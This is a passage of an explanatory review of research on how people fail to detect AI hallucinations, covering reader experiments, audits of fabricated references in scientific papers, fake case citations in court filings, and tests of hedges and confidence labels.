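People may be less able to spot errors in a specialised subject. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an early model, answer 150 patient questions that doctors had also answered on the website HealthTap. Four physicians assessed the model's answers, and the researchers classed 56% of them as high in accuracy and 44% as low.

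In one experiment, 96 members of the public each judged whether the answers to ten questions were valid, without knowing who or what had written them. They accepted 87% of the inaccurate GPT-3 answers, compared with 95% of the accurate ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. The difference between the inaccurate GPT-3 answers and the doctors' answers was not statistically significant, but people clearly didn't prefer the doctors' answers.

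Style may be part of the reason. Some of the doctors' answers had missing words and misspellings, and participants found them harder to understand than GPT-3's.

This experiment tests whether people trust poor advice, not whether they detect fabrications. Physicians had rated each answer's accuracy as "yes", "maybe" or "no". An answer with one "yes" and three "maybe" ratings counted as low in accuracy, even though no physician had rated it "no". One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained the usual treatment. GPT-3 said surgery might help but was "not guaranteed" to, which is misleading but contains no invented study or statistic.

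Participants were also imagining themselves as patients. They said they were about as willing to follow inaccurate answers as doctors' answers, but people who are actually ill might be more careful or more eager for an answer.

Doctors miss errors as well. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 primary care physicians dealt with 18 patient messages. Each message came with an AI-drafted reply that the physicians could edit before sending, and four of the drafts contained errors.

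According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without edits. If the range of 13 to 15 counts the physicians who failed on each draft, then 25% to 35% dealt adequately with each error. Medical Economics reported that all but one physician sent at least one reply that contained an error. Even so, 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

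The physicians had the expertise to judge the drafts, and in the simulation, patients' safety depended on their judgment. But their task was to answer messages, and 80% of them agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload. Verifying every sentence would reduce some of that benefit. The rates are rough because the study included only 20 physicians and four errors, and they cover errors of any kind, not only fabrications.

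### Recognising AI text is a different task

Many experiments that seem to be about fabrication instead test whether readers can tell if a person or a machine wrote a text. The best-known example is *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts* (Gao, Howard and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave ChatGPT the titles of 50 papers from five leading medical journals and asked it to write an abstract for each in the journal's style. Four members of the team then each judged 25 abstracts, knowing that some were real and others generated.

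The reviewers flagged 34 of the 50 generated abstracts (68%) and 7 of the 50 real ones (14%). Of the 59 abstracts they accepted as real, ChatGPT had written 16 (27%).

ChatGPT had no access to the papers, so it invented all the results in the generated abstracts. But the numbers were plausible. The sizes of the patient groups correlated strongly with those in the real studies (0.76), because ChatGPT gave common conditions such as hypertension more patients than rare diseases. The reviewers said that the abstracts they suspected were vague and superficial, and they sometimes relied on details such as spelling or a trial registration number. These are clues to who wrote a text, so they might have led the reviewers to flag accurate results if a researcher had used ChatGPT to polish an abstract of a real study.

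The experiment also used only 50 generated abstracts, so the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 80%. Gao and colleagues used ChatGPT's first attempt each time, and a forger who revised the text might fool more reviewers. The reviewers also knew that some abstracts were fake, which an ordinary journal reader would not.

An experiment by Kaur and colleagues shows why a hit rate means little without a false-alarm rate. They asked 49 health professionals to tell messages written by GPT-3.5 from messages written by doctors. According to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, the professionals correctly identified 73% of GPT-3.5's messages, a higher hit rate than the abstract reviewers had in Gao and colleagues' experiment. But they also attributed half of the doctors' messages to GPT-3.5, a false-alarm rate of 50%. Their d′ was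 about 0.6, compared with 1.5 for the abstract reviewers.

Most people can't recognise AI text reliably. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, collected 24 results on text and found accuracy clearly above 50% in only two. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgements of how likely it was that a machine had written a news article. They gave human-written and machine-written articles almost the same scores. This was true for all six language models tested, including small ones.

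People can be better at judging whether a text is true than at judging who wrote it. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants made both judgements about AI-written news. They recognised 45% of the legitimate articles and 59% of the fake ones as AI-written. They correctly judged the truth of 66% of the legitimate articles and 75% of the fake ones, so their hit rate for fake articles was 75% and their false-alarm rate was 34%.

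People's poor results at identifying AI authorship therefore don't show that they can't detect false statements, and learning to recognise AI text wouldn't be enough to protect them from fabrications. As more people use AI to write accurate text, an AI style becomes even weaker evidence that something is false.

### What happens when a reader misses an error

People who overlook a false statement may not have noticed anything odd, or they may have noticed and then dismissed it. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of this in the brain activity of 27 participants, using EEG, which records electrical signals through electrodes on the scalp.

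Each participant looked at a picture for six seconds and then read a description of it, one word every 0.75 seconds. The descriptions came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that processes images and text. Half of them contained a hallucination, such as an object that wasn't in the picture. After reading the description, participants pressed a key to say whether it matched the picture.

Participants judged 84% of the 120 descriptions correctly. Their accuracy on hallucinated descriptions ranged from 86% for wrong attributes, such as the number of objects, to 91% for wrong relations between objects. If they caught about 88% of the hallucinated descriptions overall, they must have wrongly flagged about 20% of the accurate ones.

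When participants recognised a hallucination, the hallucinated word produced a stronger brain response than ordinary words did. The difference began within about 0.1 seconds, in signals associated with attention. It continued at around 0.4 seconds, in a signal linked to fitting a word's meaning into its context, and at around 0.6 seconds, in a signal linked to reanalysis. When participants missed the hallucination, Zhu and colleagues found no significant difference between the hallucinated word and ordinary words in any time window or brain region.

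They also trained programs to distinguish the signals. The programs separated recognised hallucinations from ordinary words with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.98, depending on the program and the test. For separating missed hallucinations from ordinary words, the AUC was between 0.49 and 0.57, close to guessing.

This suggests that readers often take a missed error for an ordinary word, rather than doubting it and then dismissing the doubt. The evidence is limited because participants missed only about seven hallucinated descriptions each, which makes the average response to missed words imprecise. Zhu and colleagues estimate that they could have detected only medium or large differences.

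One of their own results also points to a shortage of data. The programs could tell ordinary words from recognised hallucinations. If missed hallucinations produced the same signals as ordinary words, the programs should have been able to tell them from recognised ones too, but the AUC for that comparison was only 0.46 to 0.55. With so few missed words to learn from, the programs might have failed at any comparison that included them.

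The errors in this experiment were also intrinsic hallucinations, or close to it, because each description misrepresented a picture that participants had just seen. Readers of an invented reference have no such memory to check it against, so they would have even less reason to notice a conflict. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with invented references.

### What people say they notice

Surveys are more reassuring than the experiments. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe report that 82% of the ChatGPT users they surveyed knew about hallucinations. 68% said they had encountered them, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure.

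People can only report the hallucinations they noticed. Someone who has accepted ten invented facts and caught none will truthfully answer "no" when asked if they have noticed any. One respondent said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". Among those who had noticed hallucinations, 58% said that poor quality had given them away, but readers can't catch the more convincing fabrications this way.

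Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 final-year computer engineering students how they identify hallucinations. Of the 96 comments identified in the replies, 46% described some form of verification. In the rest, students described using their own judgement, most often noticing that an answer seemed illogical, inconsistent or unexpected.

About 70% of the comments on verification mentioned an outside check, such as lecture slides, a textbook or running the code. The other 30% described going back to the same model, for example to ask for a source or how confident it was. Asking the question again can expose a guess if the answer changes, but asking for a source can produce another fabrication. Some students treated missing citations as a warning sign, although invented or incorrect sources made up nearly a quarter of the problems they reported.

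*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey of 1,503 Americans from May 2025. About 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of those who answered a question about checking its output, about 75% said they checked it at least some of the time.

Other surveys seem to contradict this. Ryser and colleagues cite one in which fewer than a third of users said they regularly verify AI content, and another in which 66% of employees relied on output without checking it. The wording probably explains much of the difference, since a person who checks one answer in ten can truthfully say "sometimes" but not "regularly". None of these figures measures how many fabrications the checks catch. In the experiment that made people search the web, they still rated subtle fabrications as more accurate than not.

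### Why the rates differ

The table compares the experiments. The d′ values are approximate because they are calculated from each experiment's overall rates, and the tasks differ too much for a strict ranking.

| Experiment | Readers | What they had to detect | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues, 2024, no warning | Public | Subtle invented details | 25% | 28% at most | unknown |
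| Nahar and colleagues, 2024, no warning | Public | Obvious invented details | 48% | 28% at most | unknown |
| Shekar and colleagues | Public | Inaccurate medical answers | 13% | 5% | 0.5 |
| Biro and colleagues | Physicians | Errors in draft replies | 25–35% | unknown | unknown |
| *Interrupting the Chain* | Public | Fake news written by AI | 75% | 34% | 1.1 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Mostly students | Descriptions that contradict a picture | about 88% | about 20% | 2.0 |
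| Gao and colleagues | Researchers | AI-written abstracts | 68% | 14% | 1.5 |
| Kaur and colleagues | Health professionals | AI-written messages | 73% | 50% | 0.6 |

How often people miss fabrications depends partly on the material. Blatant errors are easier to reject than subtle ones, so experimenters can raise or lower the detection rate by choosing which kind to use. The fake news in *Interrupting the Chain* may have been easier to doubt because readers already know that fake news exists and have opinions on many of its subjects.

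The task also matters. Participants who know that an experiment is testing accuracy look for errors, whereas people who use a chatbot at work are trying to get something done. Biro and colleagues' simulation is the closest of these experiments to ordinary work, and most of the physicians in it did not correct the errors.

Tiredness can change the results within a single session. In *Can Humans Tell?*, accuracy fell after about 30 articles, and participants increasingly called everything fake. *Industrialized Deception* (2026), which describes experiments on the same platform, reports that long exposure reduced the detection of fakes by 10.2 percentage points. These findings are hard to reconcile, because someone who calls everything fake will detect more fakes. *Industrialized Deception* also reports that more suspicious participants were no more accurate, which would happen if suspicion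 led them to mislabel more real content as well as catch more fakes.

Expertise has no consistent effect on how well people spot fabrications. Loth and colleagues found that people who reported more knowledge of a field judged articles more accurately, but the correlation was 0.35, so self-reported knowledge accounted for only about 12% of the differences in accuracy between people. Steyvers and colleagues found no clear benefit from self-rated expertise, and the physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation missed most of the errors despite working in their own field.

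Knowing where a text came from also influences experts. In a study by Shekar and colleagues, physicians who were told which answers GPT-3 had written rated those answers as less accurate than the doctors' answers. Physicians who didn't know the source rated the two about equally. Different physicians did the two sets of ratings, so some of the difference may reflect the individuals. Even if the label caused all of it, a label that lowers every rating doesn't help anyone find which answers are wrong.

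In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten specialists assessed a model's answers to scholarly questions, and five raised concerns that plausible but incorrect statements would mislead non-experts. The study did not measure how many such statements the specialists themselves missed.

None of these experiments compares intrinsic with extrinsic hallucinations under the same conditions. Zhu and colleagues' participants were much better at spotting misdescribed pictures than Nahar and colleagues' were at spotting invented details, but they also had short sentences and simple pictures. Having the source doesn't guarantee good judgement. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI answers against a full document, against retrieved passages, or with the help of another model's explanation. Those who had the explanation decided quickly but trusted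 it too much and made more mistakes, particularly with long answers. Blanchard and colleagues' review found no experiment that varied the type of content to test whether people scrutinise, for example, citations more than other claims.

The newest models in the experiments on invented details date from 2024, so the results also don't show how people respond to fabrications by current models.

Fabrications were also far more common in most of these experiments than in good current models' answers. Two thirds of the answers in Nahar and colleagues' experiments contained one, as did half the descriptions in the EEG experiment. Even in the physicians' simulation, 4 of 18 drafts had errors, a larger share than Claude Fable 5.2's 13% on AA-Omniscience. Readers who keep finding errors have a reason to stay alert. The worked example assumed that the reader would still catch 60% of fabrications when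 they became ten times rarer, but a real reader who has seen dozens of correct answers in a row may stop looking for errors.

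## Fabrications that passed professional checks

Researchers are responsible for the references in papers they submit, and lawyers for the citations in briefs they sign. Moderators, peer reviewers, opposing lawyers and judges can then check them. Invented references still get through, and it is possible to estimate how many do so in scientific papers.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest estimate, based on 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. Three of the archives hold preprints, which researchers post without waiting for peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds published biomedical journal articles, and the study used a random 10% of its recent papers.

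### Estimating an excess

A program extracted the title of each reference and looked for it in an index built from two scholarly databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It found 95.1% of the titles. Most of the other references were not fabrications, because they referred to non-academic sources or the program had misread their titles. Removing the non-academic references with GPT-4o-mini left 2.33% unmatched, and extracting the titles more carefully reduced that to 1.54%. Zhao and colleagues then searched Google Scholar for the rest.

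A reference that no search finds may still be real, because no database is complete, so Zhao and colleagues don't label any particular reference as hallucinated. They measured the share of unmatched references up to late 2022, when it was fairly stable, and took this as the normal level of error. They estimate hallucinated references as the excess above that level.

Suppose 1.0% of references were unmatched before language models came into wide use, and 1.4% are unmatched now. The method would estimate that 0.4% of all references are fabricated, or two in every seven unmatched ones, but it could not identify which ones.

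The unmatched share began to climb in 2023 and rose fastest from mid-2024. The table gives estimates for August 2025. Its last two columns show the percentage-point increase in the share of papers with unmatched references over the study period.

| Archive | Hallucinated share of references | Hallucinated references that month | Growth in papers with up to 10% unmatched | Growth in papers with at least half unmatched |
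|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 | 7.4 | 2.0 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 | 1.4 | 0.02 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025, assuming that trends up to August continued through December. The total depends heavily on PubMed Central, which accounts for nearly two thirds of the August figure. The sample from that archive has fewer than 300,000 references a month. At a hallucination rate of 0.27%, that gives about 800 hallucinated references, so the archive's August estimate of 8,140 must have been scaled up roughly tenfold. "Around 150,000" would better reflect the precision of the annual estimate.

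Most of the growth came from papers in which only a few references were unmatched. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a handful of careless authors can't explain the increase. This is less clear for SSRN, where the share of papers with at least half of their references unmatched grew by two percentage points.

Authors apparently ask a model for references, receive a mixture of real and invented ones, and add some to their papers without checking each one. An invented reference is hard for a reviewer to catch. If one of a paper's 40 references is invented, a reviewer who checks five at random has a one in eight chance of picking it.

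### How far to trust the estimate

Software that misreads references can produce results that look like fabrication. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdraws its own earlier finding that 17% of the citations in a set of AI survey papers could not be traced. The software behind that figure had joined identifiers to the text after them, dropped the spaces from titles, and mistaken pieces of tables for references.

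Subtracting the earlier level removes such errors as long as they stay equally common. An increase in errors is unlikely to explain the rise, which was similar in all four archives even though their references came in different formats. For arXiv, Zhao and colleagues used authors' source files where they could and PDFs otherwise. bioRxiv supplies structured records, and the SSRN references came from a separate registry.

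Authors may also now be citing more real works that the databases lack. Zhao and colleagues link the rise to language models. They estimated how much authors in each subfield used AI to write, based on the wording of arXiv abstracts. Subfields with more AI use had more hallucinated references, with a correlation of 0.44, and the same pattern held between individual papers. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove that a model invented any given reference.

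Other features of the method make the estimate too low. It checks only titles, so a real title with invented authors passes. The Google Scholar step also accepts a title that several papers cite, so an invented reference can count as real once enough authors have copied it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar that match no publication and exist only because other papers cite them.

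A second audit, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026 by a team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, identifies individual fabrications. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. The team took references with an identifier, such as a DOI, from PubMed Central and compared the paper each identifier led to with the paper cited. They counted a reference as fabricated if the two differed and no database contained the cited title. Among 97.1 million references, they found 4,046 fabrications in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

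Both audits found steep growth in hallucinated references, but their estimates of how common these are differ by a factor of more than 25. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample have 51 references on average, so a rate of 0.27% means about 14 hallucinated references per 100 papers. The *Lancet* audit found about one per 200 papers at the end of 2025.

Badalova and Mayr (2026) explain part of the gap in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*. The *Lancet* team verified only references with an identifier, so its count missed invented references without one. Zhao and colleagues' figure would be too high if ordinary mismatches had become more common since 2022. The *Lancet* figure is best read as a minimum, and the true level in biomedicine remains uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

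Checking by hand is more reliable than using software but slow, and it confirms only a minority of the references that software flags. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined 464 suspicious references from papers on computing education and confirmed 30 as fabricated, in 14 papers. Its standard was conservative, so some of the other 434 may be fabricated too. At the one conference with complete data for both years, confirmed fabrications rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

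### Who cites them and who gets the credit

To find out who cites hallucinated references, Zhao and colleagues compared papers that had unmatched references with similar papers from the same field and time. Because an unmatched reference may be an ordinary error, they used a regression that gives each one two probabilities:

y = α + γ + δ + βp + θq + ε

Here y is the trait of interest, such as how many papers an author had published before. The terms γ and δ adjust for field and date, α is a constant and ε is random variation. For an unmatched reference, p is the probability that it is hallucinated and q is the probability that it is an ordinary mismatch, so the two add to 1. For a matched reference, both are zero. In the example above, p would be two sevenths. The coefficient β estimates how y differs between hallucinated and matched references.

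All unmatched references from the same period have the same p, so the regression can separate β from θ only by comparing different periods. If the kind of author who makes ordinary citation errors also changed after 2022, the method would attribute some of that change to hallucination.

On arXiv and bioRxiv, papers with hallucinated references had last authors with about 62% fewer publications before 2023 than the last authors on comparable papers. The difference was 73% on SSRN and 27% in PubMed Central. By 2025, the two groups were publishing about the same amount. Hallucinated references were also more common in papers by one author or a small team. Newer researchers know less of the literature, so an unfamiliar title is less likely to seem odd to them, and they may also use language models more.

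The names in hallucinated references were 22% less likely than those in real ones to match any researcher's profile. Those that did match tended to belong to prominent people, with 69% more publications and 58% more citations than the researchers named in comparable real references. They were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to be men's names. We would expect this from a model that combines an invented title with names common in its training text.

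The same bias may affect genuine references. In papers with hallucinated references, the valid references also favoured prominent authors more than those in comparable papers did. Zhao and colleagues think this bias could redistribute more credit than the fabrications do, because models recommend many more real papers than invented ones. Their evidence here is suggestive, since they can't tell which of the valid references came from a model.

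### What moderators and journals let through

arXiv's moderators screen submissions with the help of software, but they don't systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues had access to 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, hallucinated references were 4.5 times as common in these as in accepted papers. But arXiv accepts far more papers than it rejects, and an estimated 78.8% of the hallucinated references got through. Moderators probably stopped most of the others by accident, by rejecting papers that had additional faults.

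Journals did little better at catching fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with the versions journals later published, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. Any real works miscounted as hallucinated because the databases lack them would inflate this figure, since nobody had reason to remove them. The figure also excludes rejected preprints, so it measures how often editing and review corrected papers that were published, but not how often they led journals to reject papers with fabricated references.

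A journal's standing offers limited protection. Rates were markedly lower in the top tenth of biomedical journals by impact and markedly higher in the bottom tenth, but among the journals in between they ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

Researchers who study language models make the same mistake. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025, half of them from the most recent conference. In 2026, ACL, one of the three, checked the final versions of papers it had accepted. According to Badalova and Mayr, it found that more than 100 of them cited nonexistent work. ACL has since required the affected papers to go through its normal resubmission process.

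Papers are unlikely to be corrected once they are in print. Topaz told ThePrint, an Indian news site, that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected. arXiv now suspends authors for a year if they submit unchecked output from a language model. CERN Courier (2026) quotes arXiv's scientific director as requiring "incontrovertible evidence". An estimate like Zhao and colleagues' can't provide that about any individual author.

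### Court filings

In 2023, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to oppose an airline's motion to dismiss an injury claim. Their filing in the case, Mata v. Avianca, cited and quoted at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the decisions, the two lawyers submitted supposed copies that ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty, mainly because they had stood by the false cases after others raised the problem.

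That account comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and leaves out accusations that no court took up. It contained 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that it had 2,203 by October, including 1,264 from 2026. In 933 cases, someone had cited a real authority for a point it doesn't support, so the total includes more than citations to invented authorities.

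People without a lawyer filed most of the American documents. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and counted 1,492 entries from the United States, of which 885 came from people without a lawyer and 587 involved lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

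Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked at 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. About 90% of the firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Small firms may have less time and fewer staff to check citations, but there are many of them, and Pfefferkorn doesn't compare their share of these cases with their share of all court filings. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* also mentions hallucinated citations in a filing by Sullivan & Cromwell, a large and leading New York firm.

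Penalties often depend on how the lawyer responds to the error. In June 2026, in Lnu v. Blanche, a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The judges wrote that they might have been more lenient if the lawyers had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they corrected the filing.

Newer models still produce false citations. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight successive versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of nonexistent or mismatched cases fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. At that last rate, a brief with 20 citations has a 74% chance of containing at least one error, assuming errors are independent. Newer versions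 also cited more cases per document and chose less famous ones, which take longer to verify.

Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that opposing lawyers often discover the false citations, and judges sometimes do. The database has no column for who found them, so it can't show what share each group caught. In the trademark dispute Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, opposing lawyers reported 13 false citations to the court, according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*. The lawyer responsible then filed more, including in the reply to the court's order to explain the first set.

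Opposing lawyers can also miss fabricated citations. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes a California dispute over visits to a dog, in which one lawyer's letter cited two invented cases. The other side's lawyer replied without noticing, then drafted a proposed order that cited the same cases, and the trial court adopted it. The second lawyer's client appealed because the order relied on false cases. The appeals court held that he had lost the right to complain because his own lawyer had put them in the draft.

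Lawyers have a practical reason for not looking up every case the other side cites. *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, points out that many citations support side issues that nobody disputes. Any lawyer would read a case on which the opponent's argument depends, but looking up the rest costs the client money and usually changes nothing. Judges are becoming less willing to accept this reasoning. In March 2026, a federal appeals court criticised a lawyer for copying false citations from an earlier brief and faulted the opposing lawyers for not catching them, according to EDRM's *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* (2026).

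### Reports for governments and by consultancies

In 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a report it wrote for the Australian government on the welfare system. The government had already published the report when Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a law professor at his university with a book she had never written. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Rudge knew the professor's field well enough to find the book's title absurd, but few other readers would have.

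The second case is a report on AI by the consultancy KPMG. In June 2026, Hale (2026) reported in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* that it was full of hallucinations. The article carried a warning from GPTZero, a company that makes detection software, about the rise of hallucinated citations. GPTZero had already searched papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and announced that it had found 100 hallucinations. A similar search may have exposed the errors in KPMG's report.

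Other governments have had the same problem. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases in which AI-generated text or citations slipped into official or semi-official documents. Such documents have no equivalent of a scholarly index covering all their claims, and Zhao and colleagues expect errors in them to be more common and harder to detect than in science. That is plausible, but they did not measure it.

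### Why caught cases cannot give a miss rate

A list of caught fabrications doesn't show how many went uncaught. The 2,203 cases in Charlotin's database could reflect a miss rate of 10% among about 2,450 filings that contain fabrications, or 90% among about 22,000.

Growth in the list is just as ambiguous. It could mean that more people are filing fabrications, that lawyers and judges have learned to look for them, or that judges mention them more often in written decisions. If a lawyer withdraws a false citation before the judge rules on it, the case may never appear in the list. The list also can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain fabrications, because nobody knows how many such filings there are.

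The fabrications that get caught are also unlikely to be typical. An invented case at the centre of an argument will attract more scrutiny than one on a side issue, and a filing with a dozen false citations gives the other side a dozen chances to notice. The list may therefore make fabrications seem more blatant, and the people who file them more reckless, than they usually are. The share of entries from people without lawyers is unreliable for a similar reason, since opponents and judges may check their filings more or less closely than a law firm's.

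Zhao and colleagues could estimate a miss rate because they searched for every reference, whether or not anyone had questioned it, and had the manuscripts that arXiv rejected. They divided the estimated number of hallucinated references in accepted papers by the number in all submissions to get the 78.8%. This figure describes the screening process as a whole. It can't be compared with the hit rates of people who judged each item in experiments, because most moderators and reviewers presumably never looked up the hallucinated references. It also excludes fabrications that authors caught before submitting.

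Courts would need a similar audit, in which researchers checked every citation in a random sample of filings and recorded which false ones the opposing lawyers or the judge had noticed. This would be harder than in science because complete collections of American decisions are in commercial databases that charge for access. Liu and colleagues found that this restricted access limited the performance of even their best checking software.

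## What helps people catch fabrications

Most of the fabrications in published papers and court filings probably got through because nobody looked them up. Some remedies try to get readers to check more, and others use software to find doubtful statements first. A fair test of either measures how many false answers readers reject, how many true answers they reject, and how much time they spend.

### Answers that admit doubt

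In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether people rely less on wrong answers when the system expresses doubt. They gave 404 American adults eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four and wrong on four. They could open its links or search the web themselves.

For one group, half of the system's answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The other participants saw either the same answers without hedges or no AI answers.

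| Questions answered correctly | No AI answers | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| System was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% |
| System was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% |

People rejected 48% of the system's wrong answers when it used first-person hedges, compared with 33% when it didn't, and they accepted just as many right ones. Impersonal hedges had a smaller, statistically insignificant effect on overall accuracy. But the difference between the two wordings was not significant either, so the experiment doesn't establish that first-person wording works better.

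The system hedged at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was wrong. First-person hedges seem to have made people more careful with the system as a whole. People who saw them rejected 44% of the wrong answers that had no hedge, compared with 33% for people who saw no hedges. They were also more likely than people who saw impersonal hedges to blame the hedges on the system's limitations (21% against 7%), which may explain why they were more careful even when an answer had no hedge.

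Impersonal hedges affected only the answers they were attached to. People rejected 48% of wrong answers with an impersonal hedge and 33% of those without, but they also accepted fewer right answers (83% with a hedge, 95% without). This trade-off was worthwhile only because half of the system's answers were wrong. If a system were right 90% of the time and people reacted the same way, adding impersonal hedges to 1,000 of its answers at random would lead people to reject about 15 more false answers and 105 more true ones. Hedges therefore have to be more common on wrong answers to be useful.

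First-person hedges also lowered people's average willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. The people with no AI answers did best overall and took about half a minute less per question than those who saw answers without hedges. They reported searching the web for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% for those who saw answers without hedges. A system that was right more than half the time would have compared better with searching.

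### Confidence labels and highlighted passages

A chatbot can also show its confidence beside the answer, as a label or a percentage. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American users of generative AI one screenshot each of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Some participants saw a correct answer and others an incorrect one. Most also saw a randomly assigned sign of high or low confidence.

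Participants rated answers with a high-confidence sign 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy on average, and those with a low-confidence sign 3.62. The same participants rated correct answers 3.77 on average and incorrect ones 3.62, so a meaningless sign changed ratings as much as whether the answer was correct. The sign's effect didn't differ detectably between correct and incorrect answers, which means a high-confidence sign made incorrect answers more believable too. Participants judged only a screenshot, so the experiment doesn't show whether a low-confidence sign would have led them to check the answer.

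People also disagree about what a chatbot's confidence means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users. Some took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the answer was correct, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already verified the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

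A long answer may contain both true and false statements, so a single label for all of it is crude. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared confidence displays with different levels of detail. They gave 192 graduates without medical jobs eight medical questions and GPT-4o mini's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no confidence display, and another saw a single score for each answer. A third saw a diagram that scored each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw red shading on words the model had given a low probability.

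None of the displays improved accuracy, which was 66% without a display and between 62% and 65% with one. People who saw shaded words agreed with the model more often, 73% of the time instead of 67%. People who saw the diagram checked less, clicking on links for about 32% of questions instead of 56% and searching the web for 25% instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people may have felt the diagram alone gave them enough information to judge the answer.

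The scores may not have helped because they all came from the model, and such scores are often too confident. Word probabilities are also ambiguous, since a word can be improbable either because the model is uncertain about the fact or because the sentence could continue in several equally good ways.

Marks that correctly identify errors may work better. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), some people at first rated an answer with several errors as accurate. They trusted the model less once colours marked those errors. But the researchers wrote the answer and its scores by hand, so the colours were more reliable than real software would be.

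Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, tested a tool that picks out doubtful passages, ranks them, and suggests what might be wrong and how to check it. Eighteen participants each made five checks on a long answer with this tool, and five on another answer with a simpler display that rated the support for each sentence as low, medium or high. With the tool, they made an average of 0.13 checks on passages that contained no error, compared with 1.75 with the simpler display. They also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. Their verdicts were right 72.5% of the time with the tool and 62.5% with the simpler display, but with so few participants this difference could be due to chance.

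Readers may pay less attention to text the software leaves unmarked. One participant said of an unmarked sentence that might contain an error, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents another method for marking doubtful passages, warns that users may assume someone has checked the rest.

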